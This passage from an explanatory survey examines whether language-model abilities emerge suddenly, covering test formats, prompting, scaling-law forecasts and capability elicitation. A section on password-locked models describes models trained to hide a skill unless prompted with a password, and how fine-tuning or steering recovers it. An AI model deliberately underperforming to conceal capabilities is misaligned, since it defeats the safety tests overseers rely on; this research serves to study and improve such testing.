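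It is debatable whether a better result from the probabilities should count as an ability. A model that assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence has learned something about grammar, but it may not help a student who wants to know which of two sentences is correct. Hu and Levy describe answering questions about language as a separate ability that may emerge with scale.

The direct method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 for this reason. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probability of any token they chose in one of its GPT-3.5 models.

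### How a test format can create a threshold

Hu and Frank suspected that a demanding format lowered small models' scores more than large models' scores. An equal drop for every model would make progress look slower, but not sudden. They tested 13 base models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on the same material in an easier and a more demanding format.

One test used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the easier format, a model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Suppose that after "Rachelle had bought that", it gives "chair" a probability of 0.004 and "chairs" 0.0001. The sentences are identical up to that point, so the grammatical one is about forty times as likely, and the model passes.

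In the demanding format, Hu and Frank showed the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and asked which was more grammatically correct. The model had to interpret the question, compare the sentences and match its choice to a number. Hu and Frank asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed, so a model that answered "1" regardless of the question would score 50%, the same as guessing.

A simple formula shows how this could produce a threshold. Suppose a model's accuracy in the easier format is d, and it copes with the question format on a share q of the items and guesses on the rest. Its score when asked will be

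score = q × d + (1 − q) × 50%

The table applies this to four invented models.

| Relative size of model | Accuracy from probabilities (d) | Share of questions it copes with (q) | Score when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 80% | 5% | 51.5% |
| 100 | 85% | 50% | 67.5% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 95% | 88% |

The models' knowledge of grammar improves by a steady five points at each step, but their score when asked stays near chance and then climbs by more than 36 points over the last two steps. A researcher who saw only the last column might report that knowledge of grammar emerges between the second and fourth models, but the steep rise is in their ability to handle the question format. The format therefore makes the threshold appear to be in the wrong ability, but the steep rise in q still needs an explanation.

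Hu and Frank's results fit this account fairly well. The gap between the two formats tended to shrink as models grew in all four areas tested, and the trend was statistically significant in three. The evidence was strongest for predicting the last word of a passage (p = 0.005), while the trend for grammar was only just significant (p = 0.046). The Pythia family was an exception, with a nearly constant gap in three of the four areas. Hu and Frank think this may be because its models were trained on about a tenth as much text as the others. When asked the grammar questions, both Pythia and OLMo, another open family, stayed near chance at every size.

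They found a similar pattern when they tested ten copies of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model saved during training. The model did well on the easier formats earlier in training than on the harder ones. When they read the probabilities directly, its score for predicting last words levelled off quickly. When they asked for the word in a prompt, its score kept rising for much longer, so a tester who used that prompt would have thought the model learned the skill later than it did.

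Two of the four areas are harder to interpret. In one, models had to complete a grid of digits such as this:

[5 9 3] [8 9 2] [1 9 7]

[8 4 7] [1 4 3] [5 4 2]

[1 2 2] [5 2 7] [? ? ?]

In each row, the first digits are 1, 5 and 8 in some order, the middle digit stays the same, and the last digits are 2, 3 and 7, so the answer is 8 2 3. In the demanding format the model had to write this answer, while in the easier one it only had to give it a higher probability than the other listed options. Guessing helps only in the easier format, so weak models would show a large gap between the formats even if the demanding one hid no ability.

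The other area, a set of trick questions, has the same problem. In one question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3, but the right answer is $1.50. Larger models did not do better on these questions, because they were strongly biased toward the tempting answers. This was the only area where the trend was not significant. Word prediction and grammar provide better evidence, because guessing gives no format an advantage in those areas.

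West and others (2024) found that models were often better at producing answers than at choosing them from a list. Hu and Frank suggest this could be because the wrong options in that study were deliberately misleading.

Hu and Frank's argument may also apply to Word in Context, which GPT-3 failed and the largest PaLM passed, because the model has to answer a question about the meanings of words instead of using them. GPT-3 may have distinguished the meanings when predicting text but been unable to answer the question. This is only a guess, because Hu and Frank did not include this test.

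### Whether the examples in the prompt do the work

Conversely, a good prompt might make a model look more capable than it is. Lu and others investigated this in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2023). In-context learning is picking up a task from the prompt, usually from a few solved examples. According to Berti and colleagues, the study covered 22 tasks and four model families: GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon.

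Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two of the tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which depends on memory, and a test on the grammar of made-up words. Lu and others concluded that most apparent abilities depend on in-context learning, and that fine-tuning on instructions improves scores without giving models a real ability to reason.

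Berti and colleagues reply that later models do better than those in the study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, got 96.4% on GSM8K, and OpenAI's o3 got 87.7% on a set of doctoral-level science questions. This is a good reason not to apply the study's low scores to newer models, but it does not answer the claim about where the abilities come from. Both models had extensive post-training, and their scores do not show what they could have done without it.

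PaLM's results challenge Lu and others' conclusion more directly. The model had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Kojima and colleagues gave it no solved examples, but adding one sentence to the prompt raised its MultiArith score by about 40 points. For arithmetic problems, at least, a large model needed neither kind of help. Lu and others' conclusion also depends on models failing without examples, and as Branwen pointed out, such failures may come from the prompt.

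Examples in a prompt may help without teaching the model the task. Kojima and colleagues took worked examples from a multiple-choice test of common sense and used them in prompts for multiple-choice algebra questions. The score rose from 22.4% to 31.9%, although the examples contained no algebra. With the same examples on MultiArith, where the model had to write a number, the score rose to 27.0%, far below the 78.7% from the step-by-step sentence. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing the model how to set out reasoning and an answer, which is closer to bringing out an ability than to supplying one.

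### How much help should count

Saying that a model can do a task means little without a limit on the help it may receive. If a tester can blame every failure on the prompt, no result could show that a model lacks an ability. A prompt can also give too much help. At the extreme, it could contain the answer, and copying a solution does not show that a model can solve the problem.

Searching for a prompt that works can produce false successes. Suppose a model guesses at random on a four-option question, and a tester keeps changing the wording until it gets the answer right. If the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one of n wordings will work is 1 − 0.75ⁿ, which is 76% for five wordings and 94% for ten. The tester would seem to have found the right prompt for almost every question, but the prompts would do no better than chance on new questions. Guessing is a smaller problem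 when the model has to write an answer, but the tester still knows which answer to look for.

A reasonable rule would be to fix the prompt before looking at the test questions, use it for all of them, and leave out anything that gives away the answers. "Let's think step by step" nearly meets this standard. It contains no information about any particular problem, and Kojima and colleagues used it on 12 tests. It was the best of the 16 wordings tested on MultiArith, which may slightly inflate its score there, but the second-best wording did nearly as well.

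A prompt that fixes one failure may cause another. Critics had mocked GPT-3 for giving serious answers to nonsensical questions. Someone then found that it could reject such questions when prompted to answer them with "Yo be real". Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tried a version of this prompt that included three extra examples and allowed the answer "I don't know". GPT-3 dismissed three meaningful questions as nonsense and answered "I don't know" to five that he considered quite easy. A test of whether a model can recognise nonsense therefore has to include sensible questions as well.

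With such rules in place, repeated failures count as evidence. Suppose a tester thinks there is an even chance that a model can do a task, and that any reasonable prompt would bring out the ability half the time if the model had it. After five different prompts have failed, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 3%. This assumes that the prompts fail independently, which is often untrue. Before researchers knew about chain of thought, they could have tried dozens of arithmetic prompts that all had the same flaw of not asking for intermediate steps.

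The right limit also depends on why someone is testing the model. A company that wants a model to answer customers' questions should test it with the kinds of prompts customers write. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help a criminal has to assume that the criminal will try hundreds of prompts and may also give the model tools or train it further. The same model might fail the first test and pass the second, and both results could be correct.

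### Prompt wording in newer models

Later models seem to depend less on being told to reason, at least on school mathematics. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, gave GSM8K problems to three OpenAI models. On a sample of 100 problems, GPT-4o mini got 86% right when the prompt contained only the question and 91% when it also asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o got 88% and 93%. These five-point gains are much smaller than the 30-point gain Kojima and colleagues found on the same test. The newer models probably write out some reasoning without being asked, and they have less room to improve.

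Khan also tried a stricter prompt, telling the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and use only the information in the problem. This raised GPT-4o's score from 93% to 97%. In one problem, a host needed 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests do not turn up. With the ordinary step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o reduced the number of guests by a quarter and then multiplied by 0.75 as well. With the stricter prompt, it multiplied by 0.75 only once and got the right answer.

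The same rules seemed to hurt GPT-5's performance. The model got 96.36% of 1,317 problems right with the ordinary step-by-step prompt and 94.00% with the stricter one, a difference of 31 problems. Khan's explanation is that the rules stop a weaker model from making unwarranted assumptions but lead a stronger one to read the problems too literally. If so, testers who reuse a prompt that worked well on an older model may underestimate a newer one.

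The evidence for this reversal is weak. The improvement on GPT-4o came from four problems, and if the two prompts were equally good, all four would favour the same prompt about one time in eight. Khan ran each prompt only once per problem. The paper also identifies its GPT-5 model as a preview from October 2024, about ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear which model produced the results. Because the models got nearly everything right on GSM8K with any of these prompts, the test could not reveal a large effect of wording, which would require problems that the models still often get wrong.

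## Whether performance on a task can be forecast before a model is trained

To find out whether a rise in scores is predictable, forecasters have to predict it from smaller or earlier models and then compare the prediction with the result. They have predicted averages over many tests fairly well, but scores on a single named task much less well. They have no method for forecasting abilities that nobody has thought to test.

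### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

Developers cannot afford to try out many settings on their largest models, so they want to learn from small models how a large one will turn out. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts of this kind. One was for the model's loss on the company's own computer code, which was not in the training text. Shortly after training began, the company fitted the curve

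L(C) = a × C^b + c

to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. C is the training compute, a and b are fitted constants, and c is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove. The forecast was very accurate.

The other forecast was for HumanEval, a set of problems that ask a model to write short functions in the programming language Python. Here the smaller models had at most one-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The company recorded its predictions before training finished, using only information from before it started. It assumed that performance would follow a power law:

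−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

A problem's pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that succeed. If a small model never solves a problem, the measured pass rate is zero, which has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one in the published chart. It was almost as accurate for the other groups, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

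This is good evidence that some abilities are predictable, because OpenAI made the forecast before it knew the result. But a new ability would have been most likely to appear on the 15 problems that OpenAI left out. The company also forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate, not the share of problems solved, so it did not directly predict the 67% it reported as GPT-4's HumanEval score. If a model solves one problem in 80% of attempts and another in 5%, its average pass rate is 42.5%, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 20%. Nobody outside the company can repeat the forecast, because OpenAI did not publish the model's size, compute or training method.

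OpenAI also described a task on which the trend in earlier models would have given the wrong forecast. The task, called hindsight neglect, came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which had collected tasks where larger models did worse than smaller ones. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. For example, a bet with a 90% chance of winning $20 and a 10% chance of losing $500 loses $32 on average, so taking it was a mistake even if the person happened to win.

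According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the task is misleading because good bets win and bad bets lose in every solved example in the prompt, but the model then has to judge a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won. A model that has learned from the examples to judge bets only by their outcome will get it wrong.

Accuracy had fallen as models grew, so anyone extrapolating from the earlier scores would have predicted an even worse result for GPT-4. Instead, GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. It said it planned to register forecasts for a range of abilities before training future large models, and hoped other developers would do the same.

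### Meta's two-step forecast for Llama 3

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the company forecast the accuracy of its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Meta first trained small models using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. It fitted a straight line relating their compute to their loss on the right answers, then an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy. It used the line to predict the largest model's loss from its planned compute, and the curve to predict its accuracy from that loss.

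The large model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 3,800 times as much as the largest of the small models. Despite this gap, its final score was only slightly higher than the forecast.

The second step was less ambitious than that figure suggests, because Meta also used results from its earlier Llama 2 models to fit the S-shaped curve. The largest of these had been trained with about one-fiftieth of the new model's compute, so the company already knew how accuracy changed over much of the range. The method worked even though Llama 2 had a different tokenizer and different training data, but it would not have worked for a task that every existing model failed.

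The ARC Challenge score was also fairly easy to forecast. GPT-4 had scored 96.3% the year before, and the large Llama model scored 96.9% after post-training. A forecaster who assumed that Meta would match GPT-4's score would have been very close. A test on which the best existing model scored 10% would have been a much harder check on the method.

### How a model can improve on the right answer and get the question wrong

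Meta's method assumes that the loss on the right answer largely determines accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that this link is often weak for individual multiple-choice questions, because accuracy also depends on how much probability the model gives the wrong options.

Suppose a question has four options. As a model grows, the probability it gives to the right option rises from 0.02 to 0.10, while the probability of one wrong option rises from 0.01 to 0.12. The other two stay at 0.005 each.

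| Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Loss on the right option | 3.91 | 2.30 |
| Right option's share of the four options' total | 50% | 43% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives the right answer five times the probability that the smaller model does, and its loss is much lower. But it gives a wrong option an even higher probability, so it misses a question that the smaller model got right. This could happen if the larger model had learned what kind of answer the question needs without learning to tell two similar answers apart.

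Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how closely a model's score followed its training compute. On ARC Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the right answer, but for only about 40% when they divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of all the listed options. Converting the result into accuracy weakened the relationship further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

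The Brier score did not restore predictability, because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options, as accuracy does. In Schaeffer's 2023 paper, the same score had made some jumps disappear.

Averaging over questions may not remove the problem. Moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them is close in probability to the right answer, so the effects may not cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested forecasting the probability of every option on every question. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which might help. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

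These results explain why forecasts often fail, but they come from correlations among existing models, not from attempts to predict how a new one will perform. The models were also small, with at most 13 billion parameters. A more capable model may give the right option more than half of the probability it assigns to the listed options, and its answer is then correct however it divides the rest. Wrong options should therefore make forecasting hardest when models are starting to learn a task, which is when a forecast of a new ability would be most useful.

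### Sampling until the model succeeds

When a model has to write an answer instead of choosing one, small models may score zero only because testers gave them too few attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a method that keeps sampling answers to a question until one or two are correct. The estimated success rate is the number of correct answers divided by the number of attempts. The researchers allowed up to 100,000 attempts, so they could measure success rates as low as about one in 100,000.

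They then used a formula much like OpenAI's:

success rate ≈ exp(−c × N^(−α))

N is the number of parameters, and c and α are fitted constants. Suppose a model succeeds in 0.1% of attempts and a model ten times larger succeeds in 1%. The negative natural logarithm of the success rate has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in size, models 100 and 1,000 times larger than the first will succeed in about 5% and 13% of attempts.

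To test the method, Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different mixtures of text and code. They used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the scores of one with 2.4 billion. Their most accurate forecast was for HumanEval, where they predicted 5.987% and the model scored 5.990%. They describe this as a deviation of 0.05%, the figure in their abstract.

The other forecasts were less exact. The same method, which fitted a separate curve for each question, predicted a HumanEval score about 3% too high for the second series. The forecast for a test on dates was off by about 2%, and the one for a test on guessing films from emojis by 19%. The forecasts also covered only a short range, since the largest model used only about two and a half times as much compute as the one before it. This was because the researchers increased the training data in proportion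 to model size.

The formula also failed on some tasks. Hu and colleagues tried eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model has to work out an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five, success rates rose increasingly faster than the formula predicted. On the other three, the smallest models did not succeed even in 100,000 attempts, so the researchers could not be sure of the curve's shape.

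Hu and colleagues showed mathematically that the need to get many steps right would make success rates on their curve rise more and more slowly, so it does not explain why they accelerate. If each step improves at its own steady rate, the easier steps produce quick gains at first, but the step that improves most slowly eventually limits the overall success rate.

They suggested instead that a model may contain several internal methods for the same task, and that its success rate depends on the best one. For example, one method might succeed in 0.03%, 0.25%, 1.1%, 3.4% and 8% of attempts across five models of increasing size. Another might be far worse at first but succeed in 7.7% of attempts in the fourth model and 36% in the fifth. A forecaster who had seen only the first three models would predict 8% for the fifth, which is 28 percentage points too low. A formula that assumed two methods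 fitted the researchers' results better, but they had only 20 questions per task and did not look for the methods inside the models.

PassUntil does not work for multiple-choice questions, because a model can soon succeed by guessing. It also needs a quick and reliable way to check answers. Detecting a success rate of one in 100,000 takes about 100,000 attempts, which is practical for a short piece of code but not for a task that takes a model several hours.

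### Fine-tuning small models to find the threshold

Another approach is to give small models extra help and see how much they need. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast when models would begin to do better than chance, using only models that had not yet reached that point. They described the change with a simple formula:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

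L is the model's pre-training loss, B is the score it would get by guessing, and E is the loss at which its score begins to rise. A determines how quickly the score improves after that.

When the researchers fine-tuned models on examples of a task, scores began to rise at a higher loss, and therefore in weaker models. More examples moved the threshold further. They modelled this relationship as

E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C

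where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. Suppose that the threshold is a loss of 2.6 with 10,000 examples, 2.5 with 1,000 and 2.4 with 100. Each tenfold reduction lowers it by 0.1, so with ten examples it should be about 2.3. Ten is roughly the number a tester might put in a prompt, so the forecaster would expect prompted models to start succeeding at a loss of 2.3, even if every existing model's loss is higher.

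Snell and colleagues tried this on four tests: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CoLA (grammar). They used copies of OpenLLaMA, an openly available family of models, saved at different points in training. When they predicted thresholds that larger or longer-trained models had already reached, their forecasts were within 0.1 nats on all four tests. In some cases, they could predict a threshold using models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach it.

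But an error of 0.1 nats can matter a lot. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes about five times as much compute. The figure would differ for OpenLLaMA, but a forecast this close could still leave a developer unsure whether the next model would have the ability. The researchers therefore also calculated a range of likely thresholds. For GSM8K and MMLU, most of the probability was near the true threshold, with a fairly long tail.

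The method also predicts only when scores will start to rise, not how high they will go. It requires hundreds or thousands of training examples, which may not exist for an unusual task. MMLU had no suitable training set, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on its test questions and measured their scores on a separate validation set.

### Forecasting from other companies' models

Forecasters can use results from public models instead of training their own. Ruan and others did this in their 2024 study of observational scaling laws. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), they collected benchmark scores for about a hundred public models and summarised them with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds a few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. For example, a model that does well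 on general knowledge will often do well on reading and mathematics too, so a single number can capture much of its overall ability.

Ruan and others then related this general ability to performance on harder tasks, including reasoning tasks and agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions towards a goal. If models begin to succeed at a task at a certain level of general ability, a forecaster can estimate that level using many models from different developers.

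This is probably the most practical of the three methods for an outsider, but it adds another uncertain step, because the forecaster has to predict a future model's general ability before predicting its score on a task. The relationship between the two may also change if developers start training models specifically for the task. And the method needs some models that do slightly better than chance.

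### Accurate averages, unreliable tasks

Forecasts are most successful when they combine many tests. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three different collections of web text. They found that the average share of wrong answers on a group of tests was related to the loss, L, by

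error = ε − k × exp(−γ × L)

where ε, k and γ are fitted constants. They used this formula to predict the results of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from smaller ones that had used one-twentieth as much compute in total. The table shows how far the predictions were from the true error rate, as a percentage of that rate.

| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
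|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.1% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

The averages were accurate to within 3%, but some single-task forecasts were almost useless. For example, if a model's true error rate were 30%, a forecast 80% too high would be 54%. Errors on different tasks partly cancel out in an average, so the average can be accurate even when forecasts for individual tasks are far too high or too low.

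Gadre and colleagues averaged only 17 of their 46 tasks, keeping those on which at least one model with about 154 million parameters had beaten chance by 10 percentage points. This removed most of the tasks on which an ability might appear suddenly. The forecasts also relied heavily on the largest of the smaller models, which had 1.4 billion parameters. Without it, the error in the forecast of the RedPajama average rose from 0.05% to 10.6%.

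In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks. After a simple transformation of the loss, scores closely fit a straight line on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores changed direction, jumped, scattered widely, showed no trend or fell as models improved.

The two findings are compatible. CommonsenseQA is one of the 17 tasks whose average was forecast accurately, although Lourie and colleagues found that its score changed direction as the loss fell. One irregular task has little effect on an average of 17. The 39% figure also may not apply to today's largest models. None of the models tested had more than 6.9 billion parameters, and some tasks may have shown no trend because they were too hard for all of them.

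Small changes to an experiment could also change the result. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean trend in another study, which used different models and more answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in that study, but a trend was clearer in Gadre and colleagues' data, where the models covered a wider range of loss.

The text used to measure the loss also affected which training data looked better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than those trained on C4 when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on ordinary web text. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed. A developer who relied on one such comparison could therefore choose the wrong training data.

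### What newer work adds

Some of the unreliability may come from poorly trained small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as how much the model's parameters change at each step. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on a model with 268 million.

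Trying only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size was not enough to find a reliable scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss. Four random tries would have about a 28% chance of including one that good, while 64 would have more than a 99% chance. The search was easier for larger models. At 134 million parameters, 28.1% of combinations came that close.

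Apparent breaks in a trend can therefore come from badly chosen settings in the smaller models. These experiments measured loss, however, and did not predict task performance. The researchers also warn that small errors in a fitted curve grow when forecasters extend it to much larger models. They recommend using small models mainly to learn which designs will work better rather than to predict exact results.

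*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* suggests replacing the loss with other measurements of a model, called proxy metrics. One experiment followed OLMo-3-7B, an open model, through its training and predicted its later accuracy on ARC Challenge. The typical error was about 2 percentage points with a proxy metric, compared with 7 and 13 points for two formulas based on loss. However, predicting the later stages of one training run is easier than predicting the performance of a larger model before its training starts.

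Berti and colleagues describe a related idea from Zhang and others (2024), who used simpler tasks whose scores correlate with scores on harder tasks that models learn later. GPT-3's scores on two-digit addition were a clue of this kind. It is hard to know beforehand which simple task to watch.

### Steady progress and a saturated test

The contrast between averages and single tests has been especially clear since 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it estimated that the best model's score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the score rose by about 16 points a year, so extending the trend would have given a nearly correct forecast.

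Scores on Tier 4, the hardest part of a set of difficult mathematics problems called FrontierMath, changed much more. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that the best score was about 5% when Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The scores are not exactly comparable, because the first was on the original 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43, but the corrections are unlikely to account for most of such a large rise.

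Steady progress in general ability can produce a rapid rise in a test score. Suppose that ability grows at a constant rate and that the score follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve as ability increases. A score that starts at 5% and reaches 97.6% after 14 months would be about 18% after three months, 48% after six, 79% after nine and 94% after a year. Someone who assumed that the 13-point gain of the first three months would continue at the same rate would predict only 44% after nine months.

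A better forecaster would use the S-shaped curve, but would still need to know how hard the test was. A score of 5% on 50 problems means only two or three correct answers, so one lucky answer could move the predicted date considerably. From a score of zero, the forecaster could learn almost nothing about how far away success was.

Experts also seem to have underestimated recent progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with a good record of forecasting, concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is weaker evidence about emergence than a failed scaling-law forecast, because the experts also had to guess how much developers would spend and which new training methods they would find.

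### Abilities nobody has thought to test

All these methods start with a known task. PassUntil needs a way to recognise a correct answer, Snell and colleagues' method needs training examples, and an average includes only the tests someone has chosen. The makers of AI Dungeon could not have used any of these methods to discover that players could get their fantasy game to discuss any topic.

Knowing a future model's loss is not enough to forecast its performance on a task. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and others, who extended Du and colleagues' finding about equal loss to models with different designs, as long as the training data were the same. A developer could therefore use an existing model to predict how a new design with the same loss and training data would perform. But a model with a lower loss than any before it has no existing model to be compared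 with, and even an existing model may have abilities that its users have not discovered.

Even without knowing which tasks will improve suddenly, forecasters could still estimate what share will. If 10% of the tasks in a varied collection had improved suddenly in each of the last few generations of models, they might expect about 10% to do so in the next. A developer could then plan for roughly that many surprises. The estimate would be useful only if the collection resembled the tasks people will try, and a dangerous ability could easily be missing from it.

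## Whether further training reveals an ability or adds one

Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of programming problems when prompted, and 60% after a little fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning revealed an ability the model already had, the first test was wrong, and so was any chart that used its result to show that models of that size lacked the ability. The first test was right about the original model if the fine-tuning added the ability. Snell and colleagues' forecasting method raises the same question, because it relies on fine-tuned small models succeeding at tasks they fail when prompted.

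The answer also affects who can use the ability. If a company only lets people send prompts to its model, they can use an ability that requires an unusual prompt but not one that requires further training. If the company publishes the model's parameters, anyone can do the training, and its cost matters more than the distinction.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines having an ability in terms of prompts. A model has an ability if some reasonable prompt gets good answers from it across a representative set of questions. A prompt is not reasonable if it effectively supplies the ability. For example, a tester checking whether a model can translate French words into English may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not put a French dictionary in the prompt. Such a line is harder to draw for training,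 which changes the model itself.

### Hiding a skill behind a password

When fine-tuning raises a score, researchers usually cannot tell whether the skill was there before. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding skills themselves. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that was good at programming and trained it to imitate the poor answers of a much smaller model unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, it still wrote good code. They did the same for mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU's exam questions. They then tried to restore the skills by fine-tuning without the password, as testers who did not know it would have to.

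On the tasks that required long answers, one good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. The right answer to an MMLU question is one letter, which gives the model much less information than a page of working code and is easier to memorise.

Fine-tuning on one branch of mathematics also restored the others, in most cases even when each branch had its own password. A few algebra solutions could not have taught the model geometry, so this is good evidence that the demonstrations brought back an ability the model already had. Fine-tuning on a kind of task that the researchers had not locked was much less effective.

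Fine-tuning sometimes failed to fully recover a skill that the locked model certainly had. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model ended up better than Llama but often far below its own hidden level, however many demonstrations were used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens a safety test of Claude 3 in which Anthropic used demonstrations from an earlier version of the model. When the task was explaining code mistakes, even training on the reference explanations did not restore full performance, probably because the model had first learned the skill by a different method.

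The researchers also tried training without demonstrations. In each of 50 rounds, the model wrote 640 answers, and they trained it on the best 64. This restored most of the skill at programming and at explaining mistakes. It worked badly for mathematics because the locked model was imitating a very poor mathematician and produced few correct answers to learn from. A model they had trained to write random tokens never recovered.

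Locked models are artificial, and their hidden skills may be unusually easy to restore. Most of them learned the skill first and learned to hide it later. In an experiment with tiny models that learned both at once, unlocking the skill took two to four times as many examples. Ordinary models may also have abilities that are less prominent than a skill researchers deliberately strengthened.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and others (2025) built ordinary password-locked models and a second kind designed to make the hidden ability harder to recover. In the second kind, a missing password disrupted the model's internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text). They compared three ways of recovering the ability: better prompts, fine-tuning, and steering, in which a tester adds a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs. On multiple-choice questions,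 prompts recovered the ability in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the models with disrupted activations. They found that combining methods helped, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever a tester has the access to do it.

### Training without correct answers

Demonstrations might always teach a model something. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed that possibility by fine-tuning models on labels that the models had produced themselves. One task was to judge whether a proposed solution to a school mathematics problem was right. Their software looks for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest score:

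score = α × (sum of each label's log-probability, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The constant α balances the two parts of the score. The first part is high when the base model can easily guess each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all follow one idea. The second part stops the software from labeling everything true, since two different answers to one problem cannot both be right. The software starts with about eight random labels, then adds or changes one at a time, corrects contradictions and usually keeps changes that raise the score.

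Without examples in the prompt, the base models often did no better than guessing. After fine-tuning on their own labels, they did as well as models trained on correct labels on the mathematics task and on a test of common misconceptions. The smaller of two models fell slightly short on the misconceptions test, as one might expect if the method can only draw on what a model has already learned. On a third task, judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, the models fine-tuned on their own labels beat models trained on labels from human workers.

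The method fails when the model cannot infer which concept the researchers want. They invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, then asked a 70-billion-parameter model to judge which of two poems was better. Its labels matched the invented preference no more often than chance. The researchers say the concept was not *salient*, because nothing about the quality of a poem would lead a model to connect it with the sun.

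The model could surely have spotted the word "sun", so it failed for lack of an instruction rather than an ability. Correct labels would have made the task clear without teaching the model to read. Some of the benefit of ordinary fine-tuning may likewise come from examples that clarify the task.

### One success in many attempts

For reasoning problems, most of the argument is about a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

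pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.924), a measure called pass@256. At a success rate of 0.1%, pass@256 is about 23%.

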